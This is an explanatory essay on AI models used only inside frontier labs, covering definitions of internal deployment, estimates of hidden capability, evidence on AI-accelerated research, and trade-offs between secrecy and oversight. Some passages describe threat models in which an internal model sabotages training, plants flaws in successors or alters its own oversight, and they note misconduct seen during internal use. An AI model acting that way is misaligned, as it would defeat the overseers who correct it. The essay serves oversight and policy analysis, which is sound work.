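# Secrecy and outside oversight of AI models used only inside the labs that build them

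## Models used inside AI labs, and who might oversee them

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not the company also offers the model to customers. It matters most at frontier developers, or labs, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models. Staff there use models to write software, run experiments, produce training data and test other models. Much of this work goes into building the next model, a practice called automated AI research. Staff normally use a lab's strongest model for weeks or months before customers can, and some models are never released.

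Labs have reasons to hide how they build these systems, because a thief, a competitor or a hostile state could profit from the details. But directors, governments, independent testers and the public have reasons to find out what the systems can do. Knowing what happens to a model between training and release helps show where these interests conflict.

### From training to release

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful case because Anthropic has published an unusual amount about it. The lab first pretrains a model of this type on an enormous amount of text, which teaches it to predict text. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant that behaves as the lab wants. During training, the lab saves snapshots of the model, and it may keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards.

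According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a public report on the model's abilities and safety tests, the model showed early signs of very strong general abilities during training. This worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a model back from widespread use by its own staff until it had reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours. The review was meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure. Staff received the first early version on 24 February 2026.

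The review missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only later, during monitored internal use, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes from Anthropic's own documents. Internal use is therefore partly a test, which the lab runs on its live systems.

Anthropic's testing also showed that Mythos Preview could independently find and exploit "zero-days", or previously unreported software flaws, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic decided against general release. On 7 April, six weeks after staff first had the model, it announced that it would give access only to a small number of partners who maintain important software, for defensive security work.

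Other models are released only after a long delay, or never. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for about six months before releasing it, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers what labs would do with models good enough to carry out AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. Labs have a commercial reason to keep them internal, because a model that speeds up research is worth more to its owner if competitors cannot use it. One participant expected labs to train a large model, never release it, and sell cheaper models trained to imitate it, a technique called distillation.

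Fear that the models themselves are unsafe is a newer reason to hold them back. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November 2026 that there was a debate at both companies over whether to stop releasing future frontier models and keep them for internal use. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes several delays that Anthropic announced within a week of that report. The company postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January, partly to protect the weights better. It paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models.

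The 14-day wait is the only limit on how Anthropic uses a finished model internally. A pause in releases, by itself, lengthens the period when outsiders cannot observe a model. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded to Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### Two definitions of internal deployment

Researchers disagree about what "internal deployment" covers. Stix and colleagues, writing for Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper (2026) use almost the same wording in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. By this definition, a model's internal deployment ends when the lab releases it.

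In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) reject that reading. They count any model that the lab uses for "privileged tasks", whether or not customers also have it. These are tasks that materially shape the lab's research, development or operational infrastructure, such as machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models and safety research.

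OpenAI sells its coding assistant, Codex, and has disclosed that its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. By Charnock and colleagues' definition, this is clearly internal deployment. Under the exclusive definition, it stops counting as soon as customers can use the same model. The wider definition is better for an overseer, because an error or act of sabotage in a training run does the same damage whether or not the model responsible is on sale. A reporting duty based on the exclusive definition would also lapse at release, just as staff were coming to rely on the model.

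*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, takes a middle position. It counts unreleased models and also in-house versions of released models that have greater capabilities, broader access or weaker safety filters. This definition is hard for outsiders to apply. Whether Codex qualifies, for example, would depend on how OpenAI had set up its researchers' copy, which outsiders cannot check.

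The exclusive definition does capture a real difference, though. Once a model is on the market, customers complain about it, academics probe it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper stress that a model confined to its developer generates none of these signals. Charnock and colleagues would use a separate term, "unreleased models", for models that the public cannot get. "Internally deployed" would then describe what a model does, and "unreleased" who can reach it. In March 2026 Mythos Preview was both. A finished model that sits on a server awaiting its first tests is unreleased but not internally deployed.

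### How the in-house version differs

Labs normally train the public versions of their models to refuse harmful requests, and add content filters and limits on use. Kwon and Casper write that labs often use helpful-only versions internally for research and development. Sometimes they do so for safety work. Anthropic gave a helpful-only Mythos Preview to participants in a trial of how far the model could help with virology protocols, because refusals would have prevented the trial from measuring this.

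In June 2026 Anthropic announced two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have identical weights according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5, the version for general use, has extra classifiers, programs that flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, or work that would accelerate frontier AI development. When a frontier-development classifier flags a request, a less capable Opus model answers instead. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and outside Anthropic only vetted partners can use it. Anthropic's own staff use it for jobs such as investigating a new way to steer a model's behaviour. An outside engineer who asks Fable 5 for help with a pretraining pipeline is therefore likely to get a weaker model than the one Anthropic's staff use.

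An internal model's permissions probably matter more than which requests it refuses. Kwon and Casper note that an internal system, unlike a public chatbot, can receive read access to the company's private code, write access to experimental code, the ability to launch training runs, and connections to other internal AI systems. Employees may also be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request. Stix and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could be allowed to change its own weights, its successors' training, or the mechanisms meant to oversee either. A misbehaving model with these permissions could plant a flaw in the next model, whereas a misbehaving public chatbot usually just gives a bad answer.

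It is uncertain how common such arrangements are. Stix and colleagues called their account speculative in 2025 because no public evidence then showed what access labs were granting. The labs have since disclosed more, and some of the disclosures describe precautions. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents, and Anthropic's 24-hour review came before widespread use by staff, which is earlier than any customer safeguard applies.

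### Weights, algorithmic secrets and capability facts

When a lab cites security as a reason for secrecy, the strength of that reason depends largely on which information it means. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Delaney and colleagues point out that a thief can then train away the safety measures, use the model to automate AI research, or misuse it on a large scale, with none of the developer's safeguards to prevent this.

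Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and findings that let a lab build a better model with the same computing power. A competitor who learns one still has to train a model, but gets a better one for the same money. Capability facts describe what a model can do, not how the lab made it. "It can exploit unknown flaws in major web browsers" is a capability fact, and knowing it does not enable a reader to exploit those flaws.

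Anthropic published a system card of some 245 pages for Mythos Preview, a model that the public could not use. The card covers test results, security findings and the model's misconduct, but gives little more than a general account of how Anthropic made the model. It says Anthropic trained the model on a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, then did substantial post-training. Anthropic did not release the weights.

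A security claim asserts that a fact must stay hidden because revealing it would help a thief, rival or hostile state. The claim is very hard to dispute for model weights and usually strong for algorithmic secrets. For facts about a model's capabilities, it needs an argument each time. Revealing those facts can do harm, since news of a striking ability could show a spy agency which lab is worth robbing, or show a competitor that some approach works. But a lab that refuses to discuss its model because the weights might be stolen has justified keeping only the weights secret.

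### Who the overseers are

An overseer is anyone outside a lab's management and research staff with a claim to know about its models. The main ones are the company's board, governments, third-party evaluators and the public. They differ in what they can do with information about the models and in how widely that information is likely to spread once they have it.

The board can act most directly. Directors can question the chief executive, delay a deployment or, in the last resort, change the management. To do this, they need incident reports and facts about the model's capabilities far more than details of how it was trained. Being inside the company does not guarantee that they are told anything. Stix and colleagues list ways a lab might restrict access to a new model, including one in which the chief executive and senior executives have access but the board does not.

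Unlike a director, a government can set rules for the whole industry, warn the operators of hospitals and power grids about a new kind of cyberattack, and prepare for economic or military effects. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. AI regulators depend largely on what companies choose or are required to send. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to file confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the state has no independent way to verify them.

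A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the lab that tests its models or examines its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Evaluators can establish whether a lab's statements are true, but they usually can't stop the lab from doing anything, and they need its consent to get access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to change this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, and Amodei had earlier called for companies to give them the kind of access employees have.

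Of the possible overseers, the public has the broadest interest but the least power. Voters can demand laws, customers can go elsewhere, and independent researchers can spot problems that everyone else has missed. Kwon and Casper observe that companies often fix problems once they become visible. However, telling the public something also means telling every competitor and foreign intelligence service.

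### One fact, two demands

A lab must therefore keep anything that would help thieves, rivals or hostile states out of their hands, while giving overseers enough information to judge the risks it is running. These demands rarely conflict over model weights, because a director or regulator can judge a model without owning a copy of it. They conflict more over facts that are useful to both overseers and adversaries.

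Charnock and colleagues propose that labs disclose, among other things, what share of their internal inference goes to internally deployed models. Internal inference means running trained models for the lab's own work rather than for customers. These figures would help an overseer judge what a model can do, because more computing power at run time can raise its effective abilities well beyond what its training alone would suggest. A shift of computing power towards internal use is also a sign of how fast the lab is automating its own research. A competitor could use the same figures to infer the lab's strategy, and might respond to a sudden shift by speeding up its own automation. Calling the figures "sensitive" or "safety-relevant" therefore doesn't settle whether to disclose them, but a lab can choose who receives them and in how much detail.

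A regulator cannot judge a lab's defences against dishonest employees without a description of them, but a dishonest employee could use that description to get around the defences. Delaney and colleagues propose sending it to the regulator in a confidential annex and leaving it out of the public summary.

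## Estimating how much capability is hidden inside a lab

To decide how closely to watch unreleased models, overseers need some idea of how far those models are ahead of the public ones. Outsiders cannot measure this gap directly, but they can estimate it because they know roughly how long labs have held models back and how fast models improve. The estimate depends heavily on whether AI has begun to speed up the labs' own research.

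### Why the largest gains could stay inside

Stix and colleagues argue that AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable workers, and that a model able to do their job might take a lab from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Research would then go faster, and its main product would be a better model. The lab would put that model to work as its researcher, which would speed up the search for the next one. Stix and colleagues call this a self-reinforcing loop and expect progress inside it to come in jumps, one each time the lab swaps in a new model.

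The worked example by Stix and colleagues uses algorithmic efficiency, a measure of how little computing power a lab needs to train a model to a given standard. Better methods have improved it about threefold a year, so a lab can match last year's model with a third of the computing power. Suppose automated AI research raises the improvement to ninefold a year. Since 9^(1/2) = 3, the lab would then make a year's progress at the old pace in six months. Stix and colleagues describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but in calendar time the rate doubles. After two years, the faster lab's methods would be 81 times as efficient as at the start, compared with 9 times for a lab at the old pace.

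The loop also strengthens a lab's commercial reason to keep its best model from competitors. If the model's labour is worth more than the licence fees, the lab loses by selling it, especially if the first company to reach some level of ability might take nearly the whole market. Stix and colleagues add that a lab might stay quiet to avoid provoking rivals into moving faster. Safe Superintelligence is an extreme case. The company says it plans to build only one product, a safe superintelligence, so everything it builds before then will very likely stay internal.

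Outsiders might not notice any of this, because they have followed AI progress largely through products and hardware purchases. An unreleased model has no customers, and gains from better software don't require a new data centre. Stix and colleagues conclude that very rapid progress inside a lab might produce no visible warning.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a few leaders with exclusive access to very capable AI could seize a state with much less help from other people. Seizing a state has normally required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. Stix and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of the next model and drift from using it harmlessly to using it for personal ends. The seriousness of the risk depends on how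 far the lab's internal models are ahead of public ones. A six-week lead would give such a group little that others could not soon match, but a year's lead when AI progress is accelerated might give it a great deal.

The argument has three weak points, and there is now evidence on each. Models might speed up coding without speeding up research as a whole. Each round of improvement might be harder than the last, so that the loop fades. And labs might keep releasing their best models because they need the money.

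### What labs have held back

Claude Mythos Preview has the best-documented interval between first internal use and announcement, at least six weeks, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also notes. Public access took longer. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-generation model for general use, in June, more than three months after staff started using Mythos Preview.

Six weeks is short by past standards. Besides the six months OpenAI kept GPT-4 in house, Stix and colleagues cite Voice Engine, a speech generator that OpenAI finished in late 2022 and made public in early 2024. They also cite an Anthropic employee's statement that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), OpenAI had a model in August 2025 that performed at gold-medal level on the world's most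 prestigious mathematics competition, and did not intend to release it for months. Labs did not necessarily hold these models back to gain an advantage. OpenAI, for instance, used the early Voice Engine for safety research.

Mathematics supplied the most striking evidence in autumn 2026. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had resisted proof for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of other proofs. Mills presents both as public displays of what unreleased models can do. They are weaker evidence of how much better the models themselves are, because a lab can spend far more computing power on a problem than a customer would. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), puts the difference at something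 like 10,000-fold. (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.)

More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills, for a report published in November 2026, that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. They said the companies have struggled to make these models safe enough for the public, and that some staff doubt they ever will. Some insiders want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

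These accounts are anonymous and include no measurements, and people who are frightened of a model may overrate it. But there are many such accounts, and the companies did not contradict them in the replies that Mills printed. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back even at a cost. Mills also gives an upper limit, writing that the internal models have not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field.

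### Whether AI has sped up research

The most thorough investigation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

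Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. All these figures are above 1, so Anthropic's progress has very probably sped up. Whether it has doubled is much less certain, and outsiders cannot settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

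An outsider relying only on public information would probably have made a lower estimate. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are added to the chart. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

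Anthropic's public statements were also less informative than its private ones. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

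The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about that level. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic will consider it met when progress runs twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reaches the milder conclusion that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July is low, but that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

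Less direct evidence needs more caution. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of staff who used its models, and METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. Figures on code output can instead overstate capability. Thomas Kwa of METR notes that faster coding can raise output only so far if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. If researchers spend half their time on things other than code, and each piece of code needs as much of that other work as before, even instant coding would only double their output. If a lab reports a much larger rise in code output, either the other work has become faster too or much of the extra code is worth little.

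In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. It attributed the above-trend score of its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. Within weeks, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

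Both statements could be true if the remaining problems were getting harder, because AI could then contribute a large part of each gain while the overall pace stayed the same. But Kavukcuoglu's remark is hard to reconcile with the earlier explanation, which left AI out. The October report deserves more weight for the period it covers because, unlike the interview remark, it is based on measurements. The report cannot rule out a change since then.

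The case for acceleration is therefore strong at Anthropic and unsettled elsewhere. It is harder to judge whether the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Why labs still release models

Selling models pays for the computing power that trains the next ones. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. A lab that stopped selling would have to find that money elsewhere. It could keep its best model for internal use and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate it, but this works only while the cheaper ones remain competitive.

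The gap that matters to most of society is between a lab's internal model and the best model anyone sells, and competition makes it hard for one lab to keep that gap large. In 2022, Anthropic had an internal model that an employee considered as good as ChatGPT, but the public got that level of ability from OpenAI six months later anyway. One lab's restraint leaves a large gap only if the lab is well ahead or its competitors are equally restrained. Mills's account is worrying in this respect because it describes the same debate at two leading companies.

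Secrets also get out. AI Frontiers reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned about the design of its models, and that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Mills's article was possible because employees talked. Labs also like to publicise successes, such as a famous proof, because they attract staff, customers and investors. OpenAI announced its gold-medal mathematics model long before the public could use it.

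Leaks and publicity mostly reveal that a strong model exists, along with one or two things it can do. They do not let outsiders test it for other abilities, such as planning a cyberattack. Revenue and competition do more to limit the gap between a lab's internal and public models, because they push labs to release models to customers.

### Calculating the gap

If a measure of capability doubles every d months, a lab that keeps improving for t months without releasing anything gains a factor of 2^(t/d) over its last public model. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model would complete half the time. METR (2026) says that in its original data the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Growth has since been faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable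 Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months and says that METR's November update found continued exponential growth.

| Time without a release | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 64 |

With a four-month doubling time, capability hidden during the six weeks before the Mythos announcement grew by a factor of about 1.3, which is smaller than many ordinary differences between rival models. The wait until June for general access corresponds to a factor of roughly 1.7 to 2, and a year would give a factor of 8. The two-month column assumes that research inside the lab runs twice as fast. METR's finding at Anthropic would imply roughly that speed if the four-month doubling time describes the earlier period and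 the time horizon speeds up as much as the benchmark index did. The loop that Stix and colleagues describe matters so much because a shorter doubling time increases the exponent, so halving it turns a 12-month factor of 8 into 64.

Two adjustments make the formula more realistic. First, labs improve in steps, so the gap can be larger than an estimate based only on holding time. If a lab finishes a new model every four months, each twice as good as the last, and holds each one for six weeks, its staff have twice the public capability for about a third of the time and no advantage for the rest. Second, competitors' releases narrow the gap. A lab that doubles its capability every two months for a year without releasing anything is 64 times ahead of its own last release. But if the capability of competitors' public models doubles every four months, the public frontier rises 8-fold over the same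 year, and the lab is only 8 times ahead of what people can buy.

The factors apply to time horizons, which measure only a narrow part of what models do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained, have answers a computer can check, and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An eight-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is for a skilled person new to the project, and does not mean that a model can do a day of an experienced employee's work. Newsroom America reports that, when METR tried tasks that call for judgement, its staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An overseer can therefore infer little from a factor of 8 on time horizons about whether a hidden model can choose a good research direction,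 and nothing directly about whether it can manipulate people or help make a weapon.

Models seem less capable on real work inside the labs than on the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts that extrapolate METR's measure with data on the real work that OpenAI and Google give their models. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam finds that this gap is growing, which suggests that real usefulness doubles more slowly than the benchmark and that the larger factors in the table are too high. A constant gap would not affect the table, because it would apply equally to hidden and public models.

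The measurements are also becoming less reliable as models improve. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. METR has since added longer tasks, but its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

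The gap calculation uses only the doubling time, which is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the times humans took on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

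### Signs an outsider could watch

The interval between a model's first internal use and its release is the most direct sign of hidden capability. Anthropic gave the date of first staff use in the system card for Mythos Preview, and an overseer who collected such dates for every major model would see whether the interval was growing. An announced pause in releases, like Anthropic's, should lengthen it. The method fails when a lab does not publish the date or never announces the model.

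When a lab publishes a result that an unreleased model produced, outside researchers can give the same problem to the lab's best public model with a large computing budget. If the public model succeeds, the lab's advantage was mostly computing power. If it fails repeatedly, the unreleased model is probably better. The public model may find the published solution to a famous problem online, so new problems of similar difficulty would be more informative.

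If a lab releases a model far above the trend of earlier releases, that is evidence of a large gap between its internal and public models until that day. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark scores, found that several measures of capability sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. It cautions that the speedup may be smaller in areas where correct answers are hard to verify. METR's time horizons can also be used to look for such jumps, but METR publishes them only for public models, so they can't reveal a gap that still exists.

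Changes in what a lab sells can also be a sign of hidden capability. Mills describes one possible future in which the strongest models remain inside the companies and outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. A lab moving that way might sell discoveries or finished work but stop offering newer models to customers. Its computing power might also grow much faster than its sales, which would suggest that it was using the extra computing power itself. Outsiders can estimate sales and computing power from company accounts and data-centre construction, but they would miss gains that came purely from better software.

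Accidents sometimes reveal hidden models too. Mills attributes the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to models that no customer could use.

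## Sorting what must stay secret from what can be told

Labs could spare outsiders much of this guesswork by reporting more about their unreleased models. How much they should hold back depends on how much harm a leak could do.

### The security case

A thief who steals a model's weights gets one model, which better ones will soon replace, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A competitor who had stolen this technique before it was published would have gained no model, but could have made all its later models far more usable.

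Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated the value of such thefts in *Lock Down the Labs* (2024), part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. Better methods were then making computing power about 3.2 times as effective each year, so a two-year lead in secret methods would be worth about ten times the computing power (3.2² ≈ 10), and a four-year lead about a hundred times. He compared this with US limits on chip exports, which had perhaps tripled the cost of computing power for Chinese labs. By that reckoning, stealing a single year's methods would cancel out the export controls.

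These estimates are on the high side because they assume that nobody else finds the methods independently and that the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the Chinese lab DeepSeek reportedly matched leading US models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing power, partly through better methods. This shows how much methods matter, and that labs outside the US discover them too.

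Automated AI research makes theft more dangerous, because a thief could also use a stolen model to find new methods. Aschenbrenner's worst case was such a theft just as a lab's progress began to accelerate. The thief could then accelerate its own research, and both sides would race with no time to spare for safety.

Automation also puts more of a lab's methods into records that someone can copy. Human researchers keep much of what they know in their heads, whereas an AI agent works from written instructions and leaves logs, reasoning and code behind. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of automated AI research and point out that these records make AI work easier to audit than human work. The records presumably make it easier to steal too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that an internal coding assistant with broad access to the codebase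 could pass one team's secrets to staff who aren't allowed to see them. This would undermine the defence they consider most important, compartmentalising secrets so that few people know more than one.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts the labs' present defences at roughly the third of RAND's five security levels, which should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees but not hostile states. It also lists recent lapses at Anthropic. In March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. In April, unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day its limited release began. None of these leaks came from a report to an overseer, but the April case shows that giving outsiders access also gives intruders another way in.

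In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney say they think current security is probably too weak to stop sophisticated attackers. They want stricter protection together with more government evaluations of internal models, rather than less disclosure to governments. A government that does not know which unreleased models are dangerous can hardly tell which ones most need its help against foreign spies.

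Labs also have too little reason to adopt strict security on their own. AI Frontiers argues that strict measures would slow down the lab that adopts them, while some of the benefit would go to its competitors. Aschenbrenner similarly argued that measures that slow research by 10% would hurt a single lab in competition, but that the country would be better off keeping 90% of its pace than losing everything to theft. An overseer who can see every lab's defences could require the same standard from all of them, so in this respect oversight helps to keep secrets.

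### Would openness speed up the race?

If a lab reveals that its unreleased models are far ahead, competitors may cut corners to catch up, which could do harm even if nobody steals anything.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people behaved in such a race. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between "safe" development, which moved them forward one step, and "unsafe" development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. Each unsafe choice raised the chance that a player who won or tied the race would suffer a setback. The researchers capped that chance at 10%, 60% or 90% in different groups and found no significant difference in behaviour between the 60% and 90% groups.

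The opponent's behaviour mattered more. Among 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high just after the opponent had made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence is weaker because the effect of race position was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis and not in another, and the researchers looked for it only after their planned tests had failed.

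The experiment supports the worry that risk-taking spreads when competitors can see it. It cannot show that secrecy would be safer, because every player saw their opponent's choices. Labs that know nothing about their competitors may assume the worst and race anyway.

There is a theoretical reason to think secrecy makes racing more likely. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is high enough, the firms can hold each other to the safe pace, because if one pulls ahead, the other will race too.

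This restraint works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. Suppose progress becomes visible only after a lag *L*, when a firm deploys its model. A firm that secretly works at full speed while its competitor keeps to pace *g* will be (1 − *g*)*L* ahead before the competitor notices. If safety research moves at half of full speed and the lag is six months, the secret lead equals three months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer lag makes breaking the pace more attractive.

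Even when the firms can see each other perfectly, they race if they face little danger. The model assumes that a hidden system brings neither profit nor risk until the firm deploys it, but a system used only internally can bring profit by speeding up research and risk by sabotaging it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing makes labs more secretive, which makes a proper public debate about the risks harder. If so, that secrecy also makes it harder for the labs to stop racing.

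The race objection therefore justifies limiting who learns a fact, but it is a poor reason to tell nobody. If a lab reports its progress only to a regulator, competitors have nothing to react to. The regulator could still check whether every lab was keeping to an agreed pace, and warn the others if one was not. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) similarly favours compulsory transparency, even if only government officials see the results. It draws on role-playing exercises in which the theft of weights or methods was one of the most common events.

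### Four kinds of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues give the most detailed list of what labs could report about internally deployed models. They divide the list into four categories and suggest ways to reduce the risks of each.

| Category | Sample disclosures | Benefit | Risk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on AI research benchmarks; whether the model belongs to the same family as a public one; share of internal inference that goes to internally deployed models | Shows how fast the lab is progressing and where dangers may arise | Reveals strategy or a new training run; may provoke competitors | Tell regulators and auditors first and the public after a short delay; publish normalised figures |
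| Usage | Tasks given to the models; how long they work without human steering; share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews | Shows how much damage an error could do | Reveals workflows and new uses; invites criticism | Publish a summary and give trusted third parties the details |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring methods; stress tests of safeguards; scores on tests for misaligned behaviour | Reassures outsiders and lets experts find weaknesses | Helps someone evade the safeguards; exposes poor practice | Publish a redacted account and send full documents through secure channels |
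| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how staff report incidents | Shows whether the lab could prevent or stop misuse | Embarrasses the lab | Publish a summary and allow confidential reviews |

Delayed disclosure suits facts that a release will reveal anyway, such as which family a model belongs to. Summaries are enough when the overseer's question is general. The public can learn that a lab uses models to generate training data without learning which data or how.

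Charnock and colleagues also distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. A lab can usually explain how it trains a model to be honest without exposing a weakness, but describing exactly what triggers an alarm is riskier.

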